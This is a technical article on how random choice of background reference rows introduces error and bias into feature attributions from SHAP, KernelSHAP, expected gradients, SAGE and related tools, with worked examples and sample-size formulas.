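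For a single attribution, we can get the same accuracy with fewer references by applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the single-reference attributions. We then need 738 references to get within 0.1 with 95% probability, however many features the model has. Even this is very cautious. In the running example, the normal approximation gives about 70 references for feature 1 because it uses the actual σ, whereas Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for every possible model and dataset with outputs in the same range. Lin and colleagues describe their own worst-case bounds as overly conservative in many cases.

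### Background error and coalition error

So far, only the background rows have been chosen at random. Software that also samples coalitions or feature orderings adds coalition sampling error, which is the estimated attribution minus the exact attribution for the same background sample. The total error is the sum of the coalition sampling error and the background sampling error.

Evaluating more coalitions reduces only the coalition sampling error. In the example, feature 1 adds an average of 0.30 when it joins first and 0.55 when it joins second. If the software picks orderings at random and evaluates each one with the same 100 references, the coalition sampling error is about 0.04 with 10 orderings and 0.004 with 1,000. The background sampling error is 0.043 in both cases. Since the variances of the two errors add, the total standard error falls from 0.058 to 0.043 and can't go lower without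 more references.

In the example where the sample put feature 2 first, there are only two features and therefore four coalitions. The software can evaluate all four, which makes the coalition sampling error zero, but feature 2 still comes first with that sample.

The same limitation applies to KernelSHAP. Covert and Lee (2020) proved in *Improving KernelSHAP* that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the Shapley values as the number of sampled coalitions grows. Those Shapley values depend on the coalition values the algorithm receives, so if the coalition values come from 100 fixed rows, the estimates converge to the attributions for those 100 rows.

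Covert and Lee also designed a provably unbiased version of KernelSHAP, whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions. They compared the two versions in 250 runs on one prediction from a census income dataset. The original had almost no bias and a lower variance, so they recommend it in practice. They reduced the variance further by pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. They left open how the original version's errors are distributed. *Shapley Values* (2025) describes a result that these errors approach a normal distribution, and illustrates it with a small example that compares estimates with exact Shapley values.

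All of this concerns coalition sampling error. The comparison with exact Shapley values and Covert and Lee's KernelSHAP convergence test both take the coalition values as given, so neither can detect background sampling error. Baniecki and colleagues therefore treat the choice of background rows and the choice of coalitions as separate research questions.

The two errors are often hard to separate in experiments. Hwang and colleagues changed the background sample between runs, but their seed setting had no effect on how KernelSHAP sampled coalitions, so the coalitions could change too. This matters for their German Credit data, which have 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions, because they allowed KernelSHAP at most 1,024. Their other three main datasets have eight or ten features, so KernelSHAP could evaluate every coalition, and differences between its explanations of the same model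 are due to the background sample alone.

### Drawing a new reference for each ordering

Some methods don't use a fixed background sample. Merrick and Taly describe one that draws a new reference and a new feature ordering each time it measures how much each feature changes the output. The average over many draws is unbiased as long as the reference and the ordering are drawn independently.

In the example, feature 1 changes the output by either 0 or 1 in each draw, and the probability of a 1 is 0.425. The variance of one draw is 0.244, of which 0.182 comes from the choice of reference and 0.0625 from the choice of ordering. With 100 draws, the standard error is 0.049, slightly more than the 0.043 from computing exact Shapley values for 100 references. With 10,000 draws, it is 0.005. More draws reduce both sources of error, so the error has no lower limit like the one a fixed background sample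 imposes.

The standard error from these draws includes both sources of error, which is useful for judging the final result. To measure how much each source contributes, one could try several orderings with each reference. Differences among results for the same reference would come from the orderings, and any further differences between references would come from the background data.

Drawing new references can also make better use of a limited number of model evaluations. For a model with twenty features, KernelSHAP's default settings take 208,800 evaluations with 100 references. Adding the features one at a time in a single ordering, with a single reference, takes only 20 if the software calculates f(x) once and reuses it. The same 208,800 evaluations would therefore be enough for about 10,000 references, which would cut the background sampling error to a tenth. The coalition sampling error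 might be larger than KernelSHAP's, so which method is more accurate overall depends on the model.

This advantage requires drawing the references from the full data. If the software has cut the background data to 100 rows, 10,000 draws will use each row about 100 times, and the average will approach the attribution for those 100 rows.

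## How does the error arise in expected gradients?

Expected gradients has background sampling error for the same reason as SHAP, and a second error because it looks at random points between the explained row and the references. Erion and colleagues estimate the attributions by sampling:

1. Draw a reference r at random from the training data.
2. Draw a number α uniformly between 0 and 1, and find the point r + α(x − r) on the straight line from the reference to the explained row x.
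3. Calculate the gradient at that point, which gives the slope of the output for every feature.
4. Multiply each feature's slope by x_i − r_i.
5. Repeat until there are m draws, with new values of r and α each time, and average the results.

A single backward pass computes a neural network's slopes for all the features, so an image with thousands of pixels needs no more passes than a row with ten features. Expected gradients doesn't use coalitions, so it has no coalition sampling error. Its second source of error is instead the random choice of α.

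Averaging over every possible α for a single reference gives the integrated gradients for that reference. Expected gradients is the average of these over the references, just as a SHAP value is the average of single-reference attributions.

### Variance from the references and from the points

When the draws are independent, the variance of the estimate is:

(reference variance + point variance) / m

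The reference variance measures how much integrated gradients differ from one reference to another. The point variance measures how much the result for a given reference varies with α, averaged over the references.

Take the model f = x_1 × x_2 again, with the explained row (1, 1) and the same four kinds of reference. The slope for feature 1 is the value of x_2 at the chosen point, so one draw gives feature 1:

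(1 − r_1) × [r_2 + α(1 − r_2)]

| Reference | Share of the data | One draw for feature 1 | Average over α | Variance from α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25% | α | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| (0, 1) | 30% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages over α equal the single-reference Shapley values, so the reference variance is 0.182, the same as for SHAP. The two methods give the same values for any model that is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed, as this one is. They give different values for x_1² × x_2 because it is not linear in x_1.

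Only the reference (0, 0) gives a result that depends on α. A uniform number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, and a quarter of the references are (0, 0), so sampling α at random adds 0.0208 to the variance, raising the total from 0.182 to 0.203. With 100 draws, the standard error of feature 1's attribution rises from about 0.043 to 0.045. Choosing a random feature ordering for each reference, the equivalent step in sampled SHAP, added three times as much variance (0.0625).

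Numerical integration removes the point variance by averaging the gradient over many evenly spaced points on each line. The standard error then falls back to 0.043 but no further, because the calculation still uses the same 100 references.

Extra gradient calculations are usually better used on more references than on more points per line. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, for example, computes expected gradients by averaging integrated gradients over 10 references with 20 points per line, which takes 200 gradients for each explained DNA sequence. In our example, 10 references with 20 points each would give feature 1 a standard error of 0.135, while 200 references with one random point each would give 0.032. The design with 10 references is more accurate only if the point variance is more than 19 times the reference variance. This could happen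 in a network whose gradient changes sharply along the line, but in our example the point variance is about a ninth of the reference variance.

With a single fixed reference, the reference variance is zero and all the error comes from the points. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes a case where a single reference is appropriate. If an analyst wants to know why a bank's second forecast differs from its first, the first run's inputs are the natural reference. Averaging over a wider set of references would instead explain how the second forecast differs from an average forecast.

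### Why the attributions may not add up

Exact expected gradients add up to f(x) minus the base value, but the attributions from a single draw may not. For the reference (0, 0), each feature gets α, so the total is 2α. This can be anything from 0 to 2, while the difference in output is 1. These errors tend to cancel as the number of draws grows. With 100 draws, the typical gap between the total and its correct value for the drawn references is about 0.029.

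This gap comes entirely from the random points. It disappears with numerical integration, whatever references the software has drawn, so it can't be used to detect background sampling error.

One could instead compare the total with f(x) minus the full-data base value, which takes only one model evaluation per available row. If the software has integrated accurately, any remaining gap is background sampling error. But the attributions can still be wrong when there is no gap. For example, the sample of 100 rows that put feature 2 first in SHAP also puts it first in expected gradients. With accurate integration, its attributions add up to exactly the right total, 0.75, but rank the features in the wrong order.

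The gap is also a poor guide to the ranking because the random point can change the total of the attributions without changing the difference between them. A draw with the reference (0, 0) uses the same α for both features, so the point raises or lowers both attributions equally. The order therefore reverses in about 8% of samples of 100 references, as with SHAP, and numerical integration doesn't lower that rate.

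In other models, the errors from the points can cancel in the total. For f = x_1² − x_2², with the explained row at (1, 1) and a reference at (0, 0), one draw gives x_1 an attribution of 2α and x_2 an attribution of −2α. The total is always 0, which is correct, even though the attributions depend heavily on α.

### How Captum and SHAP implement it

Captum's GradientShap makes several copies of the explained row, five by default, and pairs each copy with a random reference from the rows the user supplied. It then picks one random point on the line between each copy and its reference, multiplies the gradient there by the copy minus the reference, and averages over the copies. In the running example, five draws would give feature 1 a standard error of 0.20, almost half its full-data attribution of 0.425.

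GradientShap can also report a "convergence delta" for each draw, which compares the attributions' total with the difference in output between the copy and its reference. The documentation says the two "must be very close", but with one random point per line, there is no reason to expect that of a single draw. For the reference (0, 0), the two can differ by as much as 1. The average delta is the gap for the drawn references, which doesn't measure background sampling error.

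The variance of the draws would be more useful. If the references come from the full data, dividing that variance by the number of draws gives the squared standard error, which includes both sources of error. Captum's wrapper that makes the copies has a setting for this variance, called "vargrad", but GradientShap uses the averaging setting, so users have to calculate the variance themselves.

The same wrapper can add Gaussian noise to each copy of the explained row. GradientShap sets the noise to zero by default. SHAP's GradientExplainer has a similar option, "local_smoothing", which is also off by default. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* turns it on because noise can produce smoother attributions that better capture correlated regions of an image.

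This noise is a third source of variance. In our example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each feature would add about 0.009 to the variance of a draw, less than half as much as the random points do. Noise can also change what the method estimates. Each noisy copy has its own prediction, so the attributions add up, on average, to the mean prediction for noisy copies of the explained row minus the base value. For f = x² at x = 1, the same noise raises that mean from 1 to 1.01, and taking more draws doesn't remove the difference.

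GradientExplainer otherwise follows the same steps, with 200 draws by default. Its seed controls the choice of references, the points on the lines and the noise, so a fixed seed makes all three repeatable. Trying several seeds shows the effect of background sampling only if the explainer can draw from all the data.

Cutting the data to 100 rows first makes sense for KernelSHAP, but for expected gradients it mostly just adds error. Feature 1's standard error is 0.032 with 200 draws from the full data and 0.053 with 200 draws from a random 100 rows, because choosing the rows adds error to that from the draws. More draws would reduce it to 0.043 at best. SHAP's VGG16 example also makes 200 draws from a small set, only 50 images, so it uses each of them about four times for every image it explains.

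### Training a model and explaining a prediction

Erion and colleagues designed expected gradients partly for use during training. They add a penalty to the training objective that discourages attributions with some unwanted property, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. Integrated gradients would make each training step slow, since its inventors recommend computing 20 to 300 gradients per explanation. Liu and Avci (2019) found that using it could make training take up to 30 times longer.

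Erion and colleagues used expected gradients with one reference per training image at each step, both for the handwritten digits in MNIST and for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. They shifted each batch of images by one place, so that each image served as the reference for another in the same batch. Every image serves as a reference once per pass through the training data. The individual attributions are extremely noisy, but the network's weights change only slightly at each step, and much of the noise averages out over many steps.

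Some of the sampling error doesn't average out during training, because the image penalty depends on the absolute difference between two attributions, and noise makes absolute differences larger on average. If we applied this penalty to the two features of x_1 × x_2, the full-data difference would be 0.1. With one reference per step, the average penalty would be 0.5, because half the references give all the credit to one feature and the other half treat the two equally. With 100 references, it would be about 0.105. Training with one reference therefore also discourages attributions that vary between references, so its penalty isn't quite the same as a penalty on the full-data attributions.

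That may be harmless, or even helpful, and the case for using one reference is based on the results. On CIFAR-10, the penalised network had smoother attributions and more than twice the original network's accuracy on very noisy images. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%, but Erion and colleagues had allowed a loss of up to 10% when they set the strength of the penalty, so the drop is little evidence about the effect of the number of references.

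The other experiments used more references. A model of how leukaemia cells respond to drugs used 10 per step, and a model of patient survival used 100, which was all of its small training set.

When they displayed explanations of individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they used 100 samples rather than one. No later steps average out the error in a displayed explanation, so the error depends only on the draws used to compute it.

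### Published tests for images and genomics

Few studies seem to test how many references these explanations need. Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with other attribution methods in 18 benchmarks on synthetic data, but those benchmarks don't measure how many references expected gradients needs.

Grešová, Vaculík and Alexiou (2023) ran a more direct test in genomics. In *Using Attribution Sequence Alignment to Interpret Deep Learning Models*, they explained a network that predicts where microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, bind to their targets. They measured computing time and the variation between random background samples with 10 references and with every multiple of 50 up to 500, averaging over 10 runs at each size. They chose 100 references as the best compromise between the two.

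This is a reasonable compromise with computing time for their model, but it doesn't mean the error stops mattering above that number of references. The compromise should also differ between the two explainers Grešová and colleagues used, DeepExplainer and GradientExplainer, because only DeepExplainer takes longer with every added reference.

They later repeated the explanations of two microRNA binding sites with 10 different background samples to show how much the scores varied. *Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter* similarly compared DeepSHAP explanations across three background sets of 96 DNA sequences. Each set covered six types of sequence design and four levels of activity within each type, so the comparison shows how stable the explanations are with balanced samples, and they could vary more with purely random sets of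 96.

Many genomics studies don't take references from a dataset. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, the method that DeepSHAP builds on, and suggests shuffling the explained sequence several times and averaging over the results. The references then come from all possible shuffles of that sequence. There is no full dataset to use, but drawing only a few shuffles still causes sampling error. Making more shuffles takes little computation apart from the extra gradients.

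The number of references varies widely between papers. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* gave GradientExplainer 10 shuffled references per sequence, and *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* used 20 with DeepLIFT. *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling* used 100 with DeepSHAP, the number recommended by DeepSHAP's developers, and made them by shuffling sequences sampled from other parts of the genome. Going from 10 references to 100 reduces the background sampling error by a factor of about 3.2. GradientExplainer makes 200 draws by default, so with 10 shuffles it uses each one about 20 times, although the same number of gradients could cover 200 different shuffles.

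## When does sampling bias global explanations as well as adding noise?

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over many rows, usually by combining explanations of individual predictions. Attributions from i.i.d. references are unbiased, and they stay unbiased after linear steps such as adding them or averaging them over rows. Nonlinear steps, such as taking an absolute value or calculating a loss, can turn random error into bias, so that the result is wrong even on average over all possible background samples.

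Suppose a feature's full-data attribution is 0, but half the background samples give 0.04 and half give −0.04. The average attribution is 0, as it should be, but the average absolute value is 0.04.

### Mean absolute SHAP

To measure a feature's overall importance, people often average the absolute values of its attributions, so that positive and negative ones don't cancel out. If a row's full-data attribution is zero and the sampling error follows a normal distribution, the expected absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors. This comes from the general formula for the absolute value of a normal variable, not from a study of SHAP. The same formula shows how quickly the bias shrinks as the attribution moves away from zero:

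| Full-data attribution, in standard errors | Expected absolute value | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3.00 | less than 0.001 |

In Merrick and Taly's bicycle example, the hour of the day had an attribution of 3 with the full test set. With 100 references, the standard error was about 13, so the attribution's expected absolute value would be about 11.

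Sampling causes no bias for features the model ignores, or for a row where every reference gives an attribution with the same sign. For example, with the model f = x_1 × x_2 and the row (1, 1), no reference gives feature 1 a negative attribution, so taking absolute values has no effect.

Over a whole dataset, the bias is often small. Suppose a linear model has a normally distributed feature, and the explained rows and the m references come from the same distribution. A direct calculation shows that the expected mean absolute SHAP is √(1 + 1/m) times its full-data value. That is 0.5% too high with 100 references, 5% with ten and 10% with five, the default number of draws in Captum's GradientShap. The percentage is the same for every such feature, so the bias doesn't change their ranking. In models with interactions, the percentage can differ between features.

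Mean squared SHAP, another common score, has a simpler bias. The expected square of an attribution is the full-data attribution squared plus σ²/m, where σ is the standard deviation of the single-reference attributions. Multiplying attributions from two independent background samples, instead of squaring one, removes this bias, but the method doesn't work for absolute values.

Whitehouse and colleagues developed confidence intervals for both scores. They want to explain the true relationship between the features and the outcome, so their method must also correct for errors in the fitted model. They show that averaging the absolute values or squares of estimated attributions generally doesn't give valid intervals, because the estimates would have to converge faster than is normally possible. Their method instead takes pairs of rows, uses each row as the reference for the other, and adds correction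 terms.

Absolute values need an extra step because |φ| has a corner at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that no attribution is close to zero, since a feature may not be predictive for some people. They replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ| × tanh(β|φ|), which gets closer to |φ| as β grows, and show how fast β should grow with the number of rows. Their variance formula includes the effect of using each row as a reference, so the intervals cover that source of error too. If a feature is irrelevant for everyone, the variance goes to zero and the usual theory fails. They suggest setting a minimum variance in that case, which can make the intervals wider than necessary.

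### SAGE

SAGE scores a coalition by how much its features reduce the model's loss, compared with predicting the average output for everyone. For each foreground row, the software averages the model's output over the references and calculates the loss from that average. The average is unbiased, but the loss is not. With squared loss, an outcome y and m i.i.d. references:

expected loss = (y − v(S))² + Var(f(x_S, R_rest)) / m

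The extra term is the variance of the estimated coalition value, because the expected square of an error is its squared mean plus its variance. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) gives the same term for conditional replacement, with the model's prediction in place of y. The derivation is the same for marginal replacement and real outcomes.

The full coalition has no missing features, so the background sample does not affect its loss. Total importance is the loss of the empty coalition minus the loss of the full one. If the software also uses the background sample for the empty coalition, the total is too high by Var(f(R))/m on average.

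The bias's share of total importance depends on how well the model fits. If the model is calibrated, meaning that the average outcome for each predicted value equals that value, the total importance equals the variance of the predictions. The total is then 1% too high with 100 references and 0.2% too high with 512. If the features are also independent, every feature's score rises by the same percentage. An overfitted model's predictions can vary a lot without reducing the loss much, so the bias can be a larger share of its total importance.

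The original SAGE algorithm, by Covert and colleagues, computes the empty coalition's prediction by averaging over all available rows, but uses m references for the other coalitions. This removes the bias from the total but lowers each feature's score by Var(f(R))/(d × m) compared with using m references throughout. A feature that the model ignores then gets a slightly negative score on average. The shapiq package has a similar problem with its base value.

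The bias also affects SAGE's confidence intervals. Covert and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values if the numbers of foreground draws and references both go to infinity. But more foreground draws shrink the confidence intervals even if the number of references stays the same, so the intervals can narrow around the wrong value. Their convergence check has the same weakness because it compares the standard errors with the range of the estimated scores.

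Gnasso's simulations use a linear model with five independent features, 500 foreground rows and 20 draws to fill in the missing features. The most important feature has a true score of 4, but the ordinary estimate would average 4.2. By direct calculation, this bias is about 0.7 standard errors, so a 95% interval would contain the true score only about 89% of the time. With 5,000 foreground rows and the same 20 draws, coverage would fall to about 39%, because the interval would narrow while the bias stayed the same.

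Gnasso removes the bias by splitting the draws into two halves. Each half gives its own estimate of the coalition value, v_a and v_b, and the product of their errors replaces the squared error:

(y − v_a) × (y − v_b)

Because the halves are independent, the expected product is exactly (y − v(S))². Using halves requires no extra model evaluations. In 100 simulated datasets, Gnasso's 95% intervals contained the true score 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. The developers of another package, xplainfi, chose not to offer Covert and colleagues' intervals for statistical inference because, according to Gnasso, nobody had established how often they contain the true value.

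The product works only for squared loss, but other common losses have an upward bias too. Covert and colleagues used cross-entropy for four of their five datasets. This loss is −log p, where p is the average probability the model gives to the correct class. By a Taylor expansion, its bias is about Var(f)/(2p²m), so it is largest for coalitions where p is low.

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, had already developed confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for a related measure. It scores each coalition of features by how well the best model using only those features can predict the outcome. This measure has no background sampling error because it doesn't fill in missing features, but it also doesn't explain one particular trained model.

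### Attributions in log-odds

KernelExplainer has a "logit" link for models that output probabilities. With this link, it converts a probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and gives attributions in those units. According to the SHAP documentation, it still computes expectations in probability units, so it averages the probabilities before converting them. Alibi's *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP* calculates the base value in the same order.

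The order matters because the logit curve isn't straight. Suppose two references give probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5. Their average is 0.255, or −1.07 in log-odds, but the average of their separate log-odds is −2.30. An attribution with the logit link is therefore not an average of single-reference attributions, and it can be biased. By a Taylor expansion, the bias in the log-odds of a coalition with average probability p is approximately:

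(2p − 1) × Var(f) / (2m × p² × (1 − p)²)

This bias is negative for probabilities below 0.5 and positive for those above it, so a small sample makes the coalition's log-odds too extreme on average. The full coalition has no such bias. Each attribution is a weighted combination of these log-odds, so its bias also shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

In Alibi's census example, the base value with 100 references is −1.09 in log-odds, or a probability of about 0.25. Even if the model's probabilities varied as much as possible around that average, the formula would give a bias of only about 0.013, while the standard error could be as high as 0.23. The bias is larger for rare outcomes. With an average probability of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.03, it would be about 0.045, still much smaller than the standard error of 0.30.

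If the user instead gives KernelExplainer a function that returns log-odds and leaves the link off, the software averages log-odds and the bias disappears. This also changes the full-data explanation, so it changes the target rather than correcting the original estimate. The result for KernelExplainer may not apply to other explainers. For instance, the SHAP library's explainer for additive models has a setting called "linearize_link" that is on by default.

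### The same error in every explained row

Explaining more rows might seem to average out the background sampling error, but usually it doesn't, because the software uses the same background sample for all of them. A linear model shows this most clearly. There, SHAP compares a feature's value with its background average, so the error for a feature with weight w_i is:

−w_i × (sample average − full-data average)

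The explained row doesn't appear in this formula. If the average income in the sample is too high and the model's weight for income is positive, every applicant's income attribution is too low by the same amount. Explaining 10,000 applicants instead of ten doesn't reduce the error. In a plot of the attributions against income, all the points shift down, but the slope and the differences between applicants' attributions are still exactly right.

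In non-linear models, the errors differ between rows but can still be strongly correlated. For f = x_1 × x_2 and the four kinds of row from the earlier example, the errors in feature 1's attribution for the row (1, 1) have correlations of 0.58 to 0.88 with those for the other three rows. When all rows share the same 100 references, the standard error of feature 1's attribution is 0.043 for the row (1, 1) and 0.030 for the average over the whole dataset. If each row had its own 100 references, averaging over 1,000 rows would reduce the error from the background data to about 0.001.

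Drawing new references for each row, as innsight does for expected gradients, takes little extra computation. It makes averages over rows more precise, but it makes comparisons between rows less precise because the rows' errors no longer cancel. It doesn't remove the bias in mean absolute SHAP, since the expected absolute value of each row's estimate stays the same.

Alibi's census example illustrates how a global ranking can depend on the background sample. With 100 background rows, education had the second-highest mean absolute SHAP value and capital gain the third. With samples of 150 to 4,800 rows, capital gain always came second. Capital gain is a likely candidate for this change because a few people have very large values, so its average varies a lot between small samples. KernelSHAP couldn't evaluate every coalition, so coalition sampling error may also have contributed. With large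 background samples, the ranking stayed the same when Alibi explained 1,024 rows instead of 128.

Alibi also compares its KernelSHAP results with "exact" SHAP values. Race ranks sixth by the "exact" values but last by KernelSHAP, a difference Alibi attributes partly to the small background sample. But the code for the "exact" values multiplies each weight by the feature's value without subtracting the background average, so this comparison doesn't measure background sampling error.

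### Foreground and background rows

SAGE calculates a loss for each foreground row and then averages the losses. Averaging is linear, so using a random sample of foreground rows adds noise but no bias. Sampling the background rows adds both noise and bias because they enter the calculation before the loss.

The bias changes direction when the same sample serves as both foreground and background. Each foreground row is then one of its own references, which pulls the coalition values towards its own prediction and lowers the loss. For a calibrated model with squared loss and 100 rows, a direct calculation gives a total importance that is 1% too low on average, instead of 1% too high. Baniecki and colleagues show code for using all the rows as the foreground and for using the same small sample in both roles.

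The noise from sampling the foreground is usually larger than this bias. If the predictions follow a normal distribution and SAGE measures importance against the predictions themselves, the total has a standard error of about 14% with 100 foreground rows and about 1.4% with 10,000. Adding foreground rows therefore helps at first, but beyond some point the background sample accounts for most of the error.

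A partial dependence plot uses each row only once. It shows the model's average output as one feature varies while the other features keep their values from real rows. Baniecki and colleagues count these rows as foreground data because each row has its own curve and the plot averages the curves. The rows also act as references, since they supply the values of the other features, and each point on the plot is the value of a one-feature coalition.

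A random sample of rows doesn't bias the plot, because each point is just an average of model outputs. All the points use the same rows, so their errors are correlated. If the feature doesn't interact with any others, sampling error shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. If it does interact, sampling can also add bumps to the curve. A score based on how much the curve varies would then be too high on average, even though each point is unbiased.

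## How many background rows are enough?

The number of background rows an explanation needs depends on how accurate the attributions have to be and on σ, the standard deviation of the single-reference attributions. Nobody knows σ in advance, but a sample of references provides an estimate of it. Merrick and Taly use that estimate to calculate a 95% confidence interval for an attribution:

average ± 1.96 × s / √m

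Here s is the standard deviation of the m single-reference attributions in the sample. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the attribution for the distribution the references came from. Computing the interval requires no extra model evaluations, but the software must keep the results for each reference separate.

The same formula works when the explainer can't try every coalition and instead estimates each single-reference attribution from, say, ten random feature orderings. s includes both sources of error if the estimates are unbiased and the orderings are independent of the references. KernelSHAP doesn't fully meet either condition. Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that its regression estimates are unbiased, but they saw no sign of bias in their experiments. KernelSHAP also uses the same sampled coalitions for every reference, so you can't detect the error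 they share by comparing references within one run.

When a few unusual references account for most of an attribution, as with capital gain in the income example, a small sample often contains none of them. The 95% interval is then likely to be narrow and close to zero, so it would miss the true value far more than 5% of the time.

### From an interval to a sample size

Merrick and Taly calculated intervals for two features in the bicycle example.

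| References | Hour of day | Working day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −36 to 15 | −1 to 12 |
| Full test set | 0.0 to 5.1 | 0.6 to 2.0 |

With 100 references, we can't tell whether either feature raised or lowered the prediction. The intervals for the full test set are about a tenth as wide. These narrower intervals measure uncertainty about all the hours the model might face, with the test set treated as a sample of those hours. They don't measure background sampling error, which is zero when every available row is a reference.

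Setting the half-width of the interval equal to the largest acceptable error, e, and solving for m gives the number of references:

m = (1.96 × σ / e)²

Because e is squared, an interval a tenth as wide takes 100 times as many references. For the hour of day, that means going from 100 references to 10,000, which is roughly the size of the test set, since 2012 had 8,784 hours.

If the goal is only to match the full-data attribution, sampling without replacement reduces the number of references needed from m to m / (1 + m/n), where n is the number of available rows. Estimating the hour's attribution to within 2.5 rentals takes about 10,400 references by the first formula and about 4,800 by the second.

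The table below applies the first formula to two features of the bicycle model and to two rows explained by the model f = x_1 × x_2 from the earlier sections.

| Attribution | σ | Largest acceptable error | References needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of day, bicycle model | 130 | 2.5 | 10,400 |
| Working day, same prediction | 33 | 2.5 | 680 |
| Feature 1 of x_1 × x_2, row (1, 1) | 0.43 | 0.05 | 280 |
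| Feature 1 of x_1 × x_2, row (0, 0) | 0.22 | 0.05 | 72 |

The number of references needed can therefore differ greatly between two features of one prediction, or for the same feature between two predictions by the same model. A default of 100 references is more than enough for the last line of the table, but the first line requires about 10,000.

### Measurements on hospital data

Yuan and colleagues measured the error directly in their intensive-care study. Their data covered 44,918 admissions from MIMIC-III, a Boston hospital database, and 3,958 of the patients died. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random samples from the training data and recomputed all the explanations with each sample.

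The variance of the attributions differed widely across the 21 variables. With 100 rows, the variance summed over all patients was 325 for platelet count and 0.5 for temperature, so platelet count would need about 650 times as many rows as temperature to reach the same absolute accuracy.

The ratios are more trustworthy than the absolute figures. A sum of 325 over the 13,476 explained patients means a typical error of about 0.16 in a predicted probability. Exact Shapley values for a probability can't have a standard error above 0.1 with 100 references, so DeepExplainer's approximations or a different output scale must have contributed to the 0.16.

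Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by total absolute attribution, divided each ranking into quarters, and compared the rankings from different samples using two scores. The Jaccard index measures how much the variables in a quarter overlap between two rankings. It is the number of variables in both versions of the quarter divided by the number in either. The BLEU score, borrowed from machine translation, measures how often the same variables follow each other in the same order. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement.

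| Quarter of the ranking | Jaccard, 100 rows | Jaccard, 1,000 rows | BLEU, 100 rows | BLEU, 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Second | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Least important | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The most and least important variables had more stable ranks than those in between. Part of this pattern would appear even if every variable were equally noisy, because variables in the top and bottom quarters of the ranking can move to another quarter in only one direction.

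The BLEU scores also make the agreement look closer than it is, because Yuan and colleagues take the fourth root of the share of matching pairs. If one pair in four matches, the score is 0.71. Their average of 0.64 with 1,000 rows could mean that as few as 17% of the pairs matched. Here, 100 rows may be enough for a user who wants to know roughly which variables matter, but the exact order is unreliable even with 1,000.

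This result comes from one dataset and one model, and Yuan and colleagues did not try to determine an optimal background size. Hwang and colleagues ran similar repeated-sample tests on other data, including German Credit.

### Can a survey formula choose the number?

Bachmann, in *Efficient XAI*, proposes choosing the number of rows for SHAP with Slovin's formula, a rule of thumb from survey research:

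m = N / (1 + N × e²)

N is the number of available rows, and e is the margin of error. With a 5% margin, the formula gives 286 rows for a dataset of 1,000 and 385 for a dataset of 10,000, and it never gives more than 400. The formula is easy to use because it requires no pilot run or knowledge of the model.

Bachmann tested the rule on synthetic datasets. Attributions of middle-ranked features stayed stable, while extreme values fluctuated more. This is compatible with the hospital results, because a large attribution can vary a lot without changing rank if no other attribution is close in size. Results were more stable for categorical features and features without skewed distributions, and less stable for highly skewed targets.

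The rule worked less well when it kept under 5% of the rows. With a 5% margin, that happens in any dataset of more than 7,600 rows, where users gain most from sampling. But the error depends little on the percentage of rows kept. Fifty rows out of 1,000 and 500 out of 10,000 are both 5%, yet the standard error is about three times as large with 50 rows.

What the formula lacks is σ. Tejada and Punzalan (2012), in *On the Misuse of Slovin's Formula*, derive it from the standard sample-size formula for a proportion, such as the share of voters who support a candidate. They set the confidence level at 95%, round 1.96 up to 2, and assume a proportion of 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample. Using the result for an average, such as a SHAP value, amounts to assuming a standard deviation of 0.5. Their version for averages is:

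m = 4s²N / (4s² + N × e²)

This reduces to Slovin's formula only when s = 0.5. They also found no evidence that a statistician named Slovin proposed the formula. MathWorld's *Slovin's Formula* describes it as ad hoc and lacking mathematical rigour.

The bicycle model shows how much the missing σ matters. If the test set has 8,784 rows, the formula gives 383 background rows for a 5% margin. The 95% interval for the hour's attribution would then be about ±13 rentals, although the attribution is only 3. Entering the desired error of 2.5 rentals as e gives 0.16 of a row. If the model counted rentals in thousands, the same error would be 0.0025, and the formula would give about 8,300 rows. The formula can't guarantee accuracy because its answer changes with the unit of measurement.

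Slovin's formula is less arbitrary for models that output probabilities, because σ can't be greater than 1. In the x_1 × x_2 example, σ is 0.43, so 280 rows would be enough, fewer than the 400 the formula gives for a large dataset. But in the worst case, the same accuracy would take 1,600 rows.

### Correcting the sample with full-data averages

One can also narrow the interval without adding references. In a linear model, the background sampling error comes entirely from the difference between a feature's average in the sample and its average in the full data. Both averages are easy to calculate without running the model, so one can remove the error completely.

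Other models allow a partial correction. One fits a linear regression that predicts the single-reference attributions from the references' feature values, and then adjusts the estimate:

adjusted attribution = sample attribution − Σ over features j of b_j × (sample average of j − full-data average of j)

The b_j are the regression coefficients. This technique, called a control variate, uses the known error in one quantity to correct a related quantity whose error is unknown.

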